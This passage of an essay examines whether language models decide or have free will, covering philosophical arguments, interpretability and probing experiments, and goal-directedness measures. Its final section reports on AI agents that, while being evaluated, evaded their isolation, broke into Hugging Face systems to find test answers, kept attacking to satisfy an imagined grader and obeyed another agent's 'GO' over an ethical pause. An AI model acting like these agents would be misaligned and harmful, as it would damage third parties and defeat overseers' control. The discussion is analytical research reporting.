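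Keshet agrees with compatibilists that determinism does not rule out free will, but argues that language models fail to meet even the compatibilist conditions for it. On this view, statistical correlations rather than reasons govern their behaviour.

### Whether a trained predictor can respond to reasons

In answering compatibilists, Keshet assumes that a system governed by statistical correlations cannot also respond to reasons. Keshet bases this on how transformers work and what their training rewards, and doesn't test it by experiment.

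We can't reliably infer what a process will produce from what it rewards. Natural selection favours reproduction rather than true beliefs, but it produced animals that can weigh evidence. List quotes Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that language models may well have beliefs, since beliefs could help them make good predictions. For example, keeping track of how a judge weighed the evidence helps a model predict the verdict at the end of a court judgment. A network that only reduces its prediction errors may therefore develop states that work as beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann think that whether this happens is largely an empirical question.

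Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. Keshet says that models learn from text written by people and that sampling plays no part until training is over, but this is true only of the first stage. A finished chatbot has also learned from the scores that raters or automatic checks gave its own replies. It is therefore inaccurate to say that it only learned to predict text, though this further training doesn't prove that it responds to reasons.

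In *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), Morgan Porter tested directly whether language models respond to reasons. Porter gave the models moral dilemmas at temperature 0, so that chance could not explain any change in their answers, then introduced personal relationships or social pressure and asked them to reconsider. Porter's definition of free will, which draws on Dennett, requires a system to weigh outcomes, act in line with its values, adjust to new reasons, and notice and resolve conflicts between its decisions. The models revised their judgements when given new information or when inconsistencies came to light, and Porter concludes that they have a limited degree of free will.

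This test is too easy to pass. Porter says the hypothesis would fail if the models' decisions stayed the same whatever the prompts, so a model that simply changed its answers under pressure would pass. Porter also says that models experience psychological discomfort when their decisions conflict, but changed answers are not evidence of discomfort.

A better test would check that a model's answer changes when a morally relevant fact changes, and stays the same when only the wording changes. Models have done badly on the second part. Cheung, Maier and Lieder, whom Keshet cites, reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral questions, a bias that people did not show. Rewording a question so that "no" meant the opposite could therefore reverse the model's advice.

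These findings suggest that language models can respond to reasons, but only partially and unreliably. Fischer and Ravizza require an intelligible pattern of responses, which a model may not show if its advice depends on how a question is phrased. But newer models could do better, a possibility that an argument from the architecture is supposed to rule out.

Keshet could answer that reacting to a reason differs from recognizing it as a reason. A smoke alarm reacts to smoke, which is a good reason to leave the building, but doesn't recognize it as one. But if recognition requires states that are meaningful for the system, the reply to compatibilists depends on intrinsic intentionality after all, and a compatibilist who rejects that requirement has no reason to accept the reply.

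### The critique from Sharif University

In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran accept List's conditions as necessary for free will but deny that they are sufficient. They distinguish three levels:

1. Functional autonomy is the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without a person directing each step. Self-driving cars and language models have it.
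2. Strong free will adds the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. No current AI system has it.
3. Moral responsibility adds sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons.

The Sharif philosophers think List describes functional autonomy and calls it free will. They worry that a developer could then say the system made a decision instead of the company, which they call "algorithmic responsibility evasion".

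There is a real danger that developers will shift blame to machines, but List's definition does little to create it. List says that free will is not enough for moral responsibility, so a developer cannot use his argument to blame a machine instead. Even when an agent has free will, others may share responsibility for what it does. For example, a shop can be liable when an employee injures a customer at work, even though the employee made choices.

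The Sharif philosophers also draw on Kane's idea that free agents must be the source of their own ends, whereas developers supply a machine's goals. Strawson's regress makes being the source of one's own ends as hard for people as for machines. They also cite Nancey Murphy and Warren Brown, who hold that higher-level states such as values must really influence lower-level processes. The Sharif philosophers say that List treats such states as convenient summaries. That seems unfair to List, whose condition of causal control requires intentions to make a difference to what a system does. Finally, they cite experiments by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which people's willingness to attribute free will depended on whether they thought a machine could feel emotions such as guilt and pride. The experiments are good evidence of what people mean by "free will", but they can't show that people are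 right to make feeling a condition of it.

The critique's most useful idea is that an agent can revise its ultimate goals. A travel agent who came to care about the climate might give up selling flights, while the booking agent only looks for a better flight. The Sharif philosophers say that such a change requires consciousness, because nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. This claim is close to Véliz's, and many functionalists would dispute it. An experimenter could look for goal revision without settling that dispute, by checking whether a system ever gives up a basic goal because it conflicts with something else the system values. It would be harder to tell whether anything mattered to the system.

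### Verschure's six capacities and a test for them

Paul Verschure, who studies the brain and behaviour, proposes replacing free will with a concept that scientists can measure. He calls it Responsible Autonomy in two papers published in a Royal Society journal in November 2026. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026) argues that animals evolved this form of control to deal with others whose intentions they cannot see. Responsible Autonomy comes in degrees and requires six capacities.

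RUVID's *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports Verschure's example of someone who finds a lost wallet while hurrying to work. The table shows this example alongside his assessment of current AI.

| Capacity | The person who finds the wallet | Verschure on current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagines the owner discovering the loss | Shallow, since training fixes the system's internal representations |
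| Endogenous drive | Has needs and aims, such as getting to work on time | Absent, since people supply the objectives |
| Leeway | Thinks of finding the owner, going to the police or placing a notice | Absent, since options come from human training data and variation is luck |
| Normative self-governance | Works out what others expect and resists keeping the money | Conforms to norms but cannot revise them |
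| Diachronic integrity | Acts in keeping with a long habit of honesty | Has a longer memory but no lasting commitment |
| Experiential ownership | Recognizes the decision as their own | Doesn't compare intention, action and result with a model of itself |

*The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (Verschure, 2026) describes a process that could produce these capacities. An agent compresses its situation into a few starting possibilities, expands them into possible actions and selects one. It takes the selected action only if that action is coherent, rests on a model that has proved reliable, and has a clear enough advantage given the conflict it involves. Otherwise, the agent generates more options. Verschure defines freedom as the degree to which an act comes from the agent's own process of this kind.

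Each capacity has a formula. The one for diachronic integrity, which within a single decision measures how well an agent turns many options into one commitment, is

T = (J / J_max) × [(B₀ − B_J) / B₀] × K_J.

J is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and J_max is the most it could take. B₀ and B_J measure how evenly its attention is spread over the candidates at the start and at the end, and K_J is the coherence of the process. If an agent looks ahead 6 of 10 possible steps, its spread falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and its coherence is 0.9, then T = 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.41. If the spread grows, the middle term counts as zero. An agent that starts with only one option also scores zero, however firmly it sticks to that option.

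The formulas lead to a proposed test, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA). The tester starts by assuming that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility, then disturbs the mechanism behind each capacity. The theory predicts which internal quantity should change before the behaviour does. If the system behaves well without the predicted internal change, the tester treats it as a mimic. This is much more demanding than Porter's dilemmas or the Turing test, in which a machine only has to pass for a person in conversation.

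The possibility of deception is one reason to examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI*, Yuan (2026) identifies free will with acting from reasons that one takes to be one's own. Yuan compares an AI system that pretends to share human values while pursuing other aims to a philosophical zombie, because it shows all the outward signs of free will without having it. The example shows that good behaviour can mislead, but not that the system has no goals. To pretend to have one aim while pursuing another, a system must distinguish the two internally, so successful pretence would be evidence that it has goals, though not the ones it displays.

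Verschure's assessment of AI is a set of judgements about how current systems work, not a result of the test. Verschure calls it "diagnostic, not a benchmark run". Some of the judgements are well supported. An ordinary language model's weights don't change while people use it, and it has no bodily needs to regulate. Others need to be tested in experiments, particularly the claim that agents have no commitments that survive disruption over long tasks.

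It's also unclear how much the origin of a system's norms should count. Verschure says humans impose an AI system's norms through training. But he says his framework measures whether an agent can govern itself by norms, not how it acquired them, so even an indoctrinated person could pass. His objection to AI must then be that it cannot revise its norms, which researchers could test.

Another problem is that ESRA's internal quantities come from a theory of the brain. Verschure argues that one can measure them in any system, because they describe how control works, not what it consists of. But a language model might fail the test because it makes decisions in some other way, not because it makes none. To tell which, a tester would need evidence about the model that doesn't assume Verschure's theory.

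### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

None of these writers thinks that randomness turns a prediction into a choice. List says that free will doesn't require an indeterministic algorithm, Porter deliberately removed the randomness, and Keshet and Verschure both deny that sampling amounts to freedom. Their views give little support to the suggestion that randomness might make a language model free, or to the objection that a model cannot choose because its algorithm is deterministic.

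None of these writers treats the absence of free will as a reason to leave AI unconstrained. Keshet describes regulation and alignment as ways of "constraining and guiding" the behaviour of systems that are not moral agents. The Sharif philosophers want people and institutions to remain responsible for such systems. Verschure's suite includes the safety constraints that a deployer must impose, and he scores them separately from the evidence of autonomy. Martela, who thinks some agents have free will, wants developers to know more moral philosophy.

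The Effective Altruism Forum post *Can AI have free will?* suggests replacing the argument over the definition with specific claims. This works well for the part of the debate that is mostly about words. For example, List and the Sharif philosophers could agree on everything a self-driving car does and still disagree about whether to call it free will or functional autonomy. The choice of word may still affect whom the public blames after an accident.

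Other disagreements are about facts. Experiments can show whether a model's moral advice stays the same when the question is reworded, whether changing an agent's goal changes its actions as expected, and whether an agent keeps to a plan after an interruption. They could also show whether a model can come to reject a norm it learned in training for reasons it applies consistently elsewhere. Keshet's and Verschure's negative verdicts depend partly on the answers to these questions.

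An experiment on a language model could not show whether responsibility requires feeling, or whether a state can be meaningful for a system just because of what it does in that system. Choosing a definition would not settle these questions either, because the answers affect whom it is fair to blame. Keshet and List could agree about every computation in a model and still disagree about whether the model had made a commitment.

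## Experiments on plans, goals and preferences in language models

Deciding in the functional sense requires an internal process that responds to information and goals. Researchers have looked for such processes in language models in two ways. Some alter a model's internal activity and check whether its output changes as they predicted. Others study only the model's choices and check whether those choices fit a goal or a stable set of preferences.

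### Planning the end of a line

Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word that came much earlier. A model that produces one token at a time might write whatever makes sense and look for a rhyme only near the end of the line, or it might pick a rhyme first and write towards it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic tried to find out which Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

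"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and took the most probable token at every step. It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced this using a stand-in network that reproduces the model's internal computations with parts that people can label, called features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, without considering the rhyme until the end of the line.

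To test whether those features affected the output, the researchers altered them. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the next line tended to end in "habit", and the words before it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They then inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme, though its earlier words fit the ending. One line listed as a success after inserting "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

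They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed some, or the model doesn't always plan. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add that the evidence comes from a few examples in one model, whose internals outsiders can't inspect to repeat the work. They devised a test that takes less compute and ran it on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

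Maar and colleagues sorted first lines into rhyme families, such as lines that end in "-ing" and lines that end in "-ight". For each pair of families, they recorded the network's average activity at the end of the first line and took the difference:

s = 1.5 × (average activity for family 2 − average activity for family 1)

Adding s to the activity at a single token, which is called steering, changes the rhyme many tokens later. Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most of the steered models hit the new rhyme about as often as they hit the correct rhyme without steering. The exceptions were the models that rhymed worst without steering.

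The researchers also tested whether the coming rhyme affects the middle of the line. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the fragment. Although fragments such as "And stood for years, enduring every" had no line to rhyme with, all the models completed them with words from the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. The team found a similar effect when models answered questions. A model has to write "a" or "an" before an answer such as "heart" or "eye", and steering it towards one answer also changed the article, so the article depends partly on a noun the model hasn't yet written.

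A network could do much of this without having picked a particular word, by carrying the sound of the rhyme forward and finding a word with that sound only at the end. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes parts of such a mechanism in larger models, where some features signal that the line is nearly over and others stay active until they produce a rhyming word. The paper leaves open whether this mechanism involves planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the rhyme is concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break. In the Gemma 3 family, the paper's measure of the signal at the line break rises from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

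Jacopin (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment on two small open models and found that intervention worked at only one position, which was not the line break. Only steering with features succeeded, and six simpler methods showed no sign of planning. Maar and colleagues, however, succeeded with simple vectors, perhaps because they mostly steered between sounds, which are easier to detect at the end of a line than a particular planned word. There is good evidence from many models that the rhyme sound shapes the line in advance, but the evidence that a model chooses a particular word in advance comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

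Even the weaker finding fits the functional sense of deciding. Several continuations are available, the earlier text affects which one is selected, and the selected one influences the words that lead up to it. Over the length of one line, the represented rhyme plays part of the role that Bratman assigns to intentions. These results don't bear on free will as incompatibilists understand it, because the Anthropic team always took the most probable token, so a rerun would have produced the same couplet. No one tested whether the model endorses the tendencies that steer it, as Frankfurt's definition requires. The researchers measured how an internal state affects later words, and a state could have those effects whether or not the system is sentient.

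### Choices that researchers can predict before the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a flight-booking agent compares three fares in writing and then buys a ticket, whether it has free will under McCarthy's definition depends on whether the comparison led to the purchase, as one would naturally assume.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this assumption on a simple choice, whether to call a tool. They used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two public sets of test questions, When2Call and BFCL. Some of the questions call for a tool and others don't, for instance because none of the available tools can do the job. The researchers recorded each network's activity just before its first token of reasoning and trained a probe on it. A probe is a small statistical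 model that predicts one thing from a network's activity. This one computes

p = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here x is the list of activity values, w is a list of weights that the researchers fit to examples, and p is the predicted probability of a tool call. They scored the probe by how often it gave a higher p to a case in which the model went on to call a tool than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. Its accuracy dipped early in the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end. Its predictions from before the reasoning matched those from the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

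A good prediction doesn't show that the activity causes the choice, so Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. They used 100 fresh cases for each direction. At the strongest setting, steering reversed the choice at these rates:

| Model and questions | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
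| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task never reversed a choice, so disturbing the network is not enough to produce the effect.

The models' reasoning after steering shows the risk of taking a chain of thought at face value. In one case, the user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models sorted the changes into categories. They agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and in 53 of those they judged that the reasoning relied on invented facts, default values or user wishes.

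Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar pattern in five small models that answered questions with two options. Their probe used the activity at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. The results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five, show where the pattern breaks down:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score (chance 0.5) |
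|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe does worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helps the model most. For the other four models, its scores on that task were between 0.69 and 0.78. The models seem to work out many of those answers while they write. On easier questions, the answer is largely determined before the model writes, but it can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning on anachronisms with a misleading argument, every model changed more than half of its correct answers.

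A high probe score may also reflect the content of the prompt rather than a decision by the model. If someone asks about the weather and a weather tool is available, anybody who reads the prompt can predict a tool call, so the probe might only be detecting that a suitable tool exists. *Why2Speak* (2026) separates comprehension of the prompt from the decision itself in models that choose whether to intervene. Before the reasoning began, a probe was right about half the time about which of five types of intervention the situation called for, compared with a fifth by chance. The paper attributes this mainly to the model's comprehension of the input. The signal for the decision was absent at that point and appeared late in the reasoning.

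Steering doesn't fully remove this doubt about the tool-calling results, because a vector that represented "a suitable tool is available" would also induce tool calls. The steered reasoning about "Baby Shark" would fit that reading. But part of what functional deciding requires is a state that tracks whether a tool is suitable and controls whether the model calls it. The uncertainty is about when the model settles whether to call a tool, which seems to vary with the task.

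These results don't show that the models lack free will either. People can often predict that an honest friend will return a lost wallet, and compatibilists don't conclude from this that the friend is unfree. But the results do make it harder to show that a system chooses in McCarthy's way. If an agent writes a comparison of three flights, that is weak evidence that it compared them in order to choose, since the text may be a justification for a choice that was already nearly settled. An invented justification also isn't evidence of self-deception or embarrassment, because training on human explanations would teach a model to produce plausible reasons whether or not it felt anything.

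### How goal-directed a system is

Experiments on a network's internals require access to them, and many commercial models are closed, so a measure that needs only behaviour is easier to apply. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a measure, based on Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does.

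Their example is a mouse that stands between two squares. A piece of cheese lies on one of them, the mouse can tell which, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Let the utility U, a number for how good an outcome is, be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues compare the real mouse with imaginary ones that pursue the cheese more or less reliably. An imaginary mouse takes action a with probability

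P_β(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β U(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions. This is the softmax that language models use to pick tokens, with utilities in place of scores and β in place of 1/T. With β at 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it reaches the cheese more and more reliably. For each level of success, the formula gives the most random behaviour that achieves it, so it assumes as little as possible about the mouse.

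The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares how well the best-fitting imaginary mouse predicts the real one with how well random choice does:

MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(a) − ln(1/n)]

The number of available actions is n, and E is the average over what the real mouse does. If there are several decisions in a row, one adds up their contributions. In the example, the best β is ln 2, because exp(β) is then 2, exp(−β) is 0.5, and 2 / 2.5 is 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random choice gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19. Other mice score as follows:

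| Probability of going towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, since a goal of avoiding cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in a small simulated world with a cliff and gusts of wind. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made its moves more random. The score also fell when reaching any part of a larger area counted as success, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at it.

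A language model's score depends almost entirely on which outcomes the researcher measures. A deterministic system gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own output, because it always produces exactly that output. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that computing the measure for a model with respect to its own text would tell us little. For the booking agent, a researcher would look at the price and arrival time of the tickets it buys over many requests. The researcher would also need to run other strategies in the same environment for comparison, which could take a lot of computation in an environment as complicated as the web. A goal that predicts the agent's purchases in ordinary conditions may also stop predicting them when conditions change, which is Fleming's worry about patterns that vanish on closer inspection.

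A low score can mean that a system is incapable rather than aimless. In 2025, Tom Everitt, who also worked on MEG, and other researchers addressed this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities. They tested each model on subtasks, such as gathering information or carrying out a plan, used the results to predict how well it should do on the whole task, and compared the prediction with its actual performance. If the booking agent can compare twenty fares when that is its only task, but stops after five when it also has to book, it isn't fully using its ability for its goal. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't fully use their abilities, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference.

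The goal in the prompt therefore partly controls what these models do. People also stop revising for exams they want to pass, so the shortfall doesn't show that the models have no goals. A perfect score would show little more than that a model has a goal. A thermostat that always turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. If that score doesn't show that the thermostat has free will or feelings, it doesn't show that a language model has them either.

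### Whether a model's preferences are consistent

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences that models have apart from any goal the user gives them in a prompt. They gave models pairs of outcomes, had them say which they preferred, and checked whether the answers were consistent. For example, someone who prefers a morning flight to an evening flight, and an evening flight to a night train, should prefer the morning flight to the train.

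To summarize the answers, they fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x². The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the result is Φ(1), or about 0.84. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would go round in a circle on a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, circles made up less than 1 per cent. Consistency rose with the general ability of the model.

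In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested whether surveys can establish the cultural values of language models. Changing how the questions were presented shifted the models' answers considerably, though it shouldn't matter to someone with settled values. The researchers concluded that small choices of method can determine what such an evaluation finds.

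The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Mazeika and colleagues presented the options in both orders and combined the answers. Suppose a model picks the morning flight 90 per cent of the time when it is listed first and 40 per cent of the time when it is listed second. The combined figure is 65 per cent, which looks like a mild preference for mornings and can fit into a consistent ranking, even though each answer depends heavily on the order of the options. A forced choice can also make indifference look like a preference, because "no preference" is not one of the available answers.

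A model decides in the functional sense only if its choice depends on what the options are. It fails that condition when it picks an option because of its place in the list, even if the average over many answers looks sensible. People's answers to surveys also depend on order and wording, so some instability is compatible with having preferences. Instability comes in degrees, which a researcher can measure by shuffling the options. Perfect consistency wouldn't indicate free will or feeling, since a spreadsheet that ranks flights by price is perfectly consistent and has neither.

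### Agents without a task

In all these experiments, a researcher supplies either the goal or the options. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed both as far as possible. Each agent's instructions included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agent ran in cycles, and its output from each cycle became a private note to itself for the next. It had tools for storing memories and for messaging a human operator, who sent only brief replies. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, for ten cycles a run.

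The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies, proposed a search algorithm that uses "negative pheromones" to mark bad routes, wrote a program to test it and looked for bugs, although it could not run the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its ninth cycle by messaging the operator, began by reading its own notes instead, and then switched to predicting broader categories of action. In the other seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

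GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in every run. If the patterns were equally likely and the runs independent, a model would show the same pattern in all three runs only one time in nine, so three of the six models doing so is more than expected. The low temperature settings Szeider used don't necessarily explain the repetition, because Grok 4 ran at temperature 0 and still showed a different pattern each time. Three runs per model is still a small sample.

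The agents were also less free of instructions than the word "task-free" suggests. The prompt describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and tells it to choose what to explore, and the harness restarts it after every cycle, so an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying. The prompt left the subject open, and the models chose one and pursued it over several cycles. Willison denies that language models have agency in the human sense because they don't form their own goals. These runs show goals that no user specified, but they don't refute Willison, because the choice of ant colonies most plausibly came from training. Szeider thinks that training data and features of each model's design explain the patterns. Someone who requires agents to be the ultimate source of their goals won't count this as agency, but human hobbies don't meet that standard either.

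Claude Opus 4.1 wrote in one run that its "first moment of consciousness is paradoxical". To test how much weight such statements deserve, Szeider gave each of the six models the records of all 18 runs as if they were its own history and asked it to rate its experience from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a mental life as rich as a human's). When the models rated their own runs, GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 averaged 1, Opus 4.1 averaged 5.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8.3. Ratings of the same history could range from 1 to 9, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23. The ratings depended heavily on which model was answering, so they can't be reliable reports of what happened in the run. Szeider doesn't claim that the agents are conscious and attributes the self-reflection to patterns in text written by people.

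### De Wynter's objection

Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, thinks that much of the research on language models is flawed before the first experiment begins. To make this point in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, de Wynter (2026) built a simple neural network inside Age of Empires II, a strategy game from 1999. *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II* explains that a goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge stands for 1, and that the game's scripting tools move the goats through logic gates. The network takes two inputs and outputs 1 only if both are 1. De Wynter has also designed a training circuit that works in a hardware simulation, but he is still scripting it in the game.

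This network is too small to plan rhymes. The argument relies instead on a proof that an idealized version of the game could carry out any computation that a computer can, including all those of a language model. Lego bricks could do the same, and so could the people of Greater Boston if they texted each other the intermediate results, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*. The replies would match the language model's, but hardly anyone would say that Boston felt fear or empathy. De Wynter concludes that our impression of a humanlike mind depends partly on how the model is presented, such as through quick answers in a familiar chat window. He takes no position on whether language models have humanlike attributes, but he wants researchers to state in advance what they would measure.

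This is a strong objection to claims about fear or empathy. It resembles Searle's Chinese room but assumes less, because one can accept that the replies alone don't show whether Boston feels anything without agreeing that it feels nothing. The objection is much weaker against functional deciding. Suppose that the people of Boston worked through Claude's computations for the carrot poem. At the line break, some of their messages would encode "rabbit". If somebody altered those messages in the right way, the second line would end in "habit". The text messages would contain everything that the Anthropic researchers measured. It sounds odd to say that Boston planned a rhyme, but this seems to be because we think nobody in the city understands or intends the poem, and the functional sense doesn't require that anyone does.

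De Wynter also accuses researchers of circular reasoning. If they assume that a model has a sense of morality and design an experiment to bring it out, a positive result only repeats their assumption, and a negative result doesn't show whether the assumption or the experiment was wrong. The Decoder reports that de Wynter examined 315 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026 and found that 57 per cent assumed humanlike traits. Of the 47 papers that studied such traits, 77 per cent concluded that models have them.

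The charge of circularity fits some of the work on free will, such as Porter's inference of psychological discomfort from changed answers, but it doesn't fit every experiment that begins with a hypothesis about a model's inner workings. The Anthropic team expected improvisation and found evidence against it. When Maar and colleagues steered a model towards "-ight", the rhyme might not have changed, or the last word might have changed while the words before it stayed the same. An experiment isn't circular if its results could have counted against the hypothesis and the researchers said beforehand which results would.

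As a remedy, de Wynter proposes starting from a "null" assumption, that nothing about a language model is unique, and reporting what the model does under stated conditions. This updates Morgan's canon, a rule from nineteenth-century research on animals that one shouldn't explain behaviour by a higher mental process if a simpler one will do. For the booking agent, this would mean replacing "it wants the cheapest flight" with a prediction, for example that it will buy the cheapest suitable ticket in at least 95 of 100 trials, whatever order the fares appear in, and will change its choice when the traveller's needs change. The network of goats fails any such test because it has two inputs, one output and nothing that represents a goal, but a much larger herd that ran the whole agent would pass.

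## Incidents and court rulings: who is said to have acted

De Wynter proposes replacing claims about what a system "wants" with predictions that someone can check, which suggests a way to read news reports. A reader can take a sentence saying that an AI system decided something, rewrite it so that the system decides nothing, and compare the two. If the new sentence explains events just as well, the verb added nothing. But the new sentence may no longer explain why events happened as they did, or no longer show who has to answer for them, and either can happen without the other.

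### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of them got round these restrictions, and some broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test.

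Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026), attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. The public did not know whose system it was until 21 July, when OpenAI announced that the models were its own.

Descriptions of the incident differed widely. Sam Altman named no actor in his statement: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Fortune (2026) reported that the agents "appeared to decide on their own" to work together. The National's editorial *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) presents the attack as an example of human-designed "systems behaving exactly as they were designed to".

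If "as designed" means that the behaviour came from how OpenAI had trained and set up the models, much evidence supports this. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the evaluation prompted the models to pursue advanced attacks and that it had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. Its longer August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), added that training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. OpenAI later found that giving the models the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100.

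The description "as designed" is false if it means that the designers chose this course. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, and nobody there picked Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI now warns of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The lack of human direction alone doesn't show that the agents decided anything, because natural events such as landslides also happen without it.

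The best evidence that the agents acted, in the functional sense, is a mistake they made. Most already had the correct answer to their task, but some had read how the published version of ExploitGym works and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had exploited the intended flaw. In many cases, agents kept attacking Hugging Face for this reason days after they had the answer. OpenAI's own grader made no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

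The agents kept working for days after they had the answer because they represented the grader as stricter than it was, much as Davidson's man empties a cup of coffee because he thinks it is tea. Someone who knew only that training had rewarded high scores would have expected them to stop at that point. Part of the evidence for this explanation is the agents' written reasoning, which can be a poor guide to what caused a choice. OpenAI could check by repeating the test in a sealed copy and telling some of the agents that only the answer counts. If only those agents stopped early, the reasoning was accurate on this point.

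The agents also didn't all behave alike. Some saw what the others were doing and withdrew, and one of these wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Another noted that its task didn't cover attacks on an outside company and paused, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. "Behaving as designed" describes the agents that withdrew as well as those that attacked, so it can't explain why they differed. Their contexts and random draws differed, and only an experiment could show whether the reasons they wrote down also affected what they did. If so, the agent that paused responded to a moral reason, but so weakly that an instruction from an agent it didn't know overrode it.

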